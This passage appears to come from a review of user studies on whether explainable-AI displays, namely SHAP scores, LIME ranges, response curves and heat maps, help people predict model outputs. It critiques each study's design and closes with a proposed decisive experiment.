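Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that curves aren't designed to show importance. They couldn't ask questions that suited curves better, because the other displays didn't contain the answers. Their results are good evidence that people struggle to read contributions from curves, but don't show whether people with curves are worse at predicting what the model will do.

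A follow-up experiment added explicit values to the curves, including each feature's contribution, which readers could see by pointing at the plot. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations. Readers could answer the questions almost directly from these values, so an improvement was to be expected, but the result still suggests that a score can make a curve easier to use.

### Predicting a change from a score

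Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots of the same scores. Across two experiments, 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree answered questions about predicted house prices in Boston. Bar charts and waterfall plots worked about equally well, even on questions about adding up contributions, which waterfall plots are designed to make easier. Force plots did worse in the first experiment. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots brought no notable improvement.

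Collaris and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP scores can't show this, but 91% of participants said that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper. They counted these answers as wrong because the scores didn't support them, and didn't report how often the model's predicted price would have moved in the direction participants gave. The 91% therefore measures how often participants drew a conclusion that the scores can't justify, not how often that conclusion was false.

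Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, come closest to comparing curves and scores directly. They first interviewed nine people about a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Four of the nine used the sign of a SHAP score to infer which way to change a feature. With response curves, all nine got the direction right, but they also treated a curve's steepness or shape as a measure of the feature's importance to the current prediction. All nine assumed that the effects of changing several features could be added, which is true only if the features don't interact.

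In the online study that followed, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or response curves for two applicants, then answered ten questions about two other applicants with the same type of display. Among those who got no further help, people who saw scores answered 49.3% of the questions correctly, and people who saw curves answered 40.1% correctly.

These percentages don't show which display is better for prediction, because the two groups had different correct answers. When asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, people with curves had to give the direction of the change, while people with scores had to choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Someone who correctly guessed the model's response from a score got no credit. People with scores were right 67.6% of the time on the questions that scores could answer. Their overall accuracy implies that they recognised an unanswerable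 question only about 37% of the time.

Providing both displays may not prevent these mistakes. When the nine interviewees saw scores, curves and a third type of explanation together, they often used their favourite for everything. One interviewee wrongly ranked the features from the curves, then took the SHAP scores' agreement with that ranking as proof that the method was sound.

A chatbot was more effective. It used a language model to recognise when the current display lacked the information to answer a question, explained why, and showed a display that had it. People practised with the chatbot and took the test without it. Their accuracy was 76.0% with scores and 72.0% with curves. For a version that explained the problem but didn't show another display, accuracy was only 61.5% with scores and 49.2% with curves.

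### Earlier studies

Data scientists also misread these displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine an income model whose data contained planted faults. For example, the researchers had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the model's predictions at that age. The plot for age showed the spike, which a single score would have hidden, but only 4 of the 11 questioned it. One accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the 6 problems they were tested on, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

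Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some used a tool for additive models, which plots the curve the model uses for each feature, and the others used the SHAP package. Those with the additive model answered more questions correctly, felt more confident and found the work less demanding. But the survey can't establish that curves improve prediction. Both tools showed scores as well as plots of effects against feature values, the tools explained different models, and the questions also tested whether people could read the plots.

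In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave people a table of loan requests, shaded by SHAP score, and then asked them eight questions that required predicting the model's output for other requests. The 40 people supervised by a researcher averaged 2.85 correct answers, and the 107 working alone online averaged 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86. Both groups had also seen the model's predictions for many requests, which could account for some of this modest advantage. No group saw the predictions without the scores, so the study doesn't show how much the scores helped.

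*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP among 46 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted how a model would classify two homes that it had misclassified. At first, 20 of 48 predictions were right with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP, and the methods' average scores on the whole task didn't differ significantly. After participants saw more explanations, including some for misclassified homes, the numbers of right predictions rose to 31 and 23, and LIME's average score was significantly higher than SHAP's. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the test homes and questions were the same both times. This study didn't include a group without explanations either.

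LIME's display resembles a curve in that it gives a range of values for each feature, such as 0.26 to 0.36. People using SHAP, by contrast, struggled to find the value at which a feature began to favour a different class. However, LIME's ranges varied between examples, which confused many participants.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested explanations of an image classifier and included a control group that saw none. People with machine learning experience predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the classifier's answer. They were right 56.9% of the time without explanations and between 54.2% and 68.1% of the time with heat maps, depending on the type. None of the differences was statistically significant, even for artificial heat maps designed to point to the right answer. The margins of error were about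 10 to 12 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

Im and colleagues also found that ordinary heat maps may make people less likely to notice a pattern in a model's behavior. When the model had classified a photograph as containing no bus or train, blurring the photograph rarely changed the model's answer. Most people without explanations noticed this, but only 12.5% of those with ordinary heat maps mentioned it.

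### Feeling sure and being right

People's opinions of a display are a weak guide to how well they understand the model. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the correlation between perceived and actual comprehension was only 0.33. People trusted curves most, even though the model was biased and recommended loans far more often to men than to women. Those who saw curves were also the least likely to notice this bias, so their trust may have been a sign that they had missed something.

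People can also stay confident that they understand a model until they see how well they predicted it. The online participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any SHAP scores and 4.75 afterwards. Their rating was still 4.63 after they answered the prediction questions, and fell to 3.64 only when they saw how many they had got wrong. Similarly, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that people predicted a system less accurately at higher noise levels but rated it as equally predictable.

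Collaris and colleagues found that people who considered a display more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly, so ratings have some value. But a survey of preferences can't replace a test of how well people predict the model.

### Replacing the reader with a formula

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) remove human error from the test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They predict the model's output for a new input by adding the height of each feature's centred curve at the new value to the average output. The closer this prediction is to the model's output, the more usable information the curves contain.

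To include SHAP and LIME, the researchers first average the scores of inputs with similar feature values. This turns the scores into curves, so the comparison is between different types of averaged curve. When features are independent, partial dependence gives the best possible additive predictions, and SHAP did slightly worse in the tests. On real datasets with dependent features, SHAP did best.

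Even a person who reads averaged curves perfectly and adds them up will miss interactions. The formula's accuracy is therefore an upper limit for people using the same curves and method, but it doesn't show how close they would get.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that gives one group per-input curves and another group scores, then has both make the same predictions. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses the right kind of task, asking people to predict bike rentals with the help of an additive model's curves. But everyone sees the same curves, and the experiment compares a language-model assistant with written guidance.

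A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to see no explanation, slopes, contribution scores with their baseline, or response curves. All groups would see the same inputs and outputs and have the same amount of time. Anonymous feature names would stop people from relying on what they know about crime or income.

Participants would then predict the model's numerical outputs, and the researchers would measure how far off the predictions were. Some questions would change one feature by a stated amount. Others would change two features together, because people could otherwise read every answer off a curve. Forward simulation would use new inputs without explanations, so that nobody could succeed by adding up scores. Participants would rate their confidence before learning their results.

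The experiment also needs at least three models: one close to linear, one with strongly curved responses but no interactions, and one with strong interactions. In the nearly linear model, a slope contains almost all the information that a curve does, so if curves helped there, the reason would have to be how they present it. If curves helped only with the curved model, people would be using the shape. If curves didn't help with that model either, these readers would gain nothing from the additional detail, even if it was accurate.

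Four displays and three models make 12 combinations. With 53 people in each, the number Xuan and colleagues planned for, the experiment would need 636 people. It could need more to detect a difference between models in the benefit of curves. Repeating the experiment with 5 features and then with 30 would show how quickly any advantage of curves disappears as the number of plots grows.
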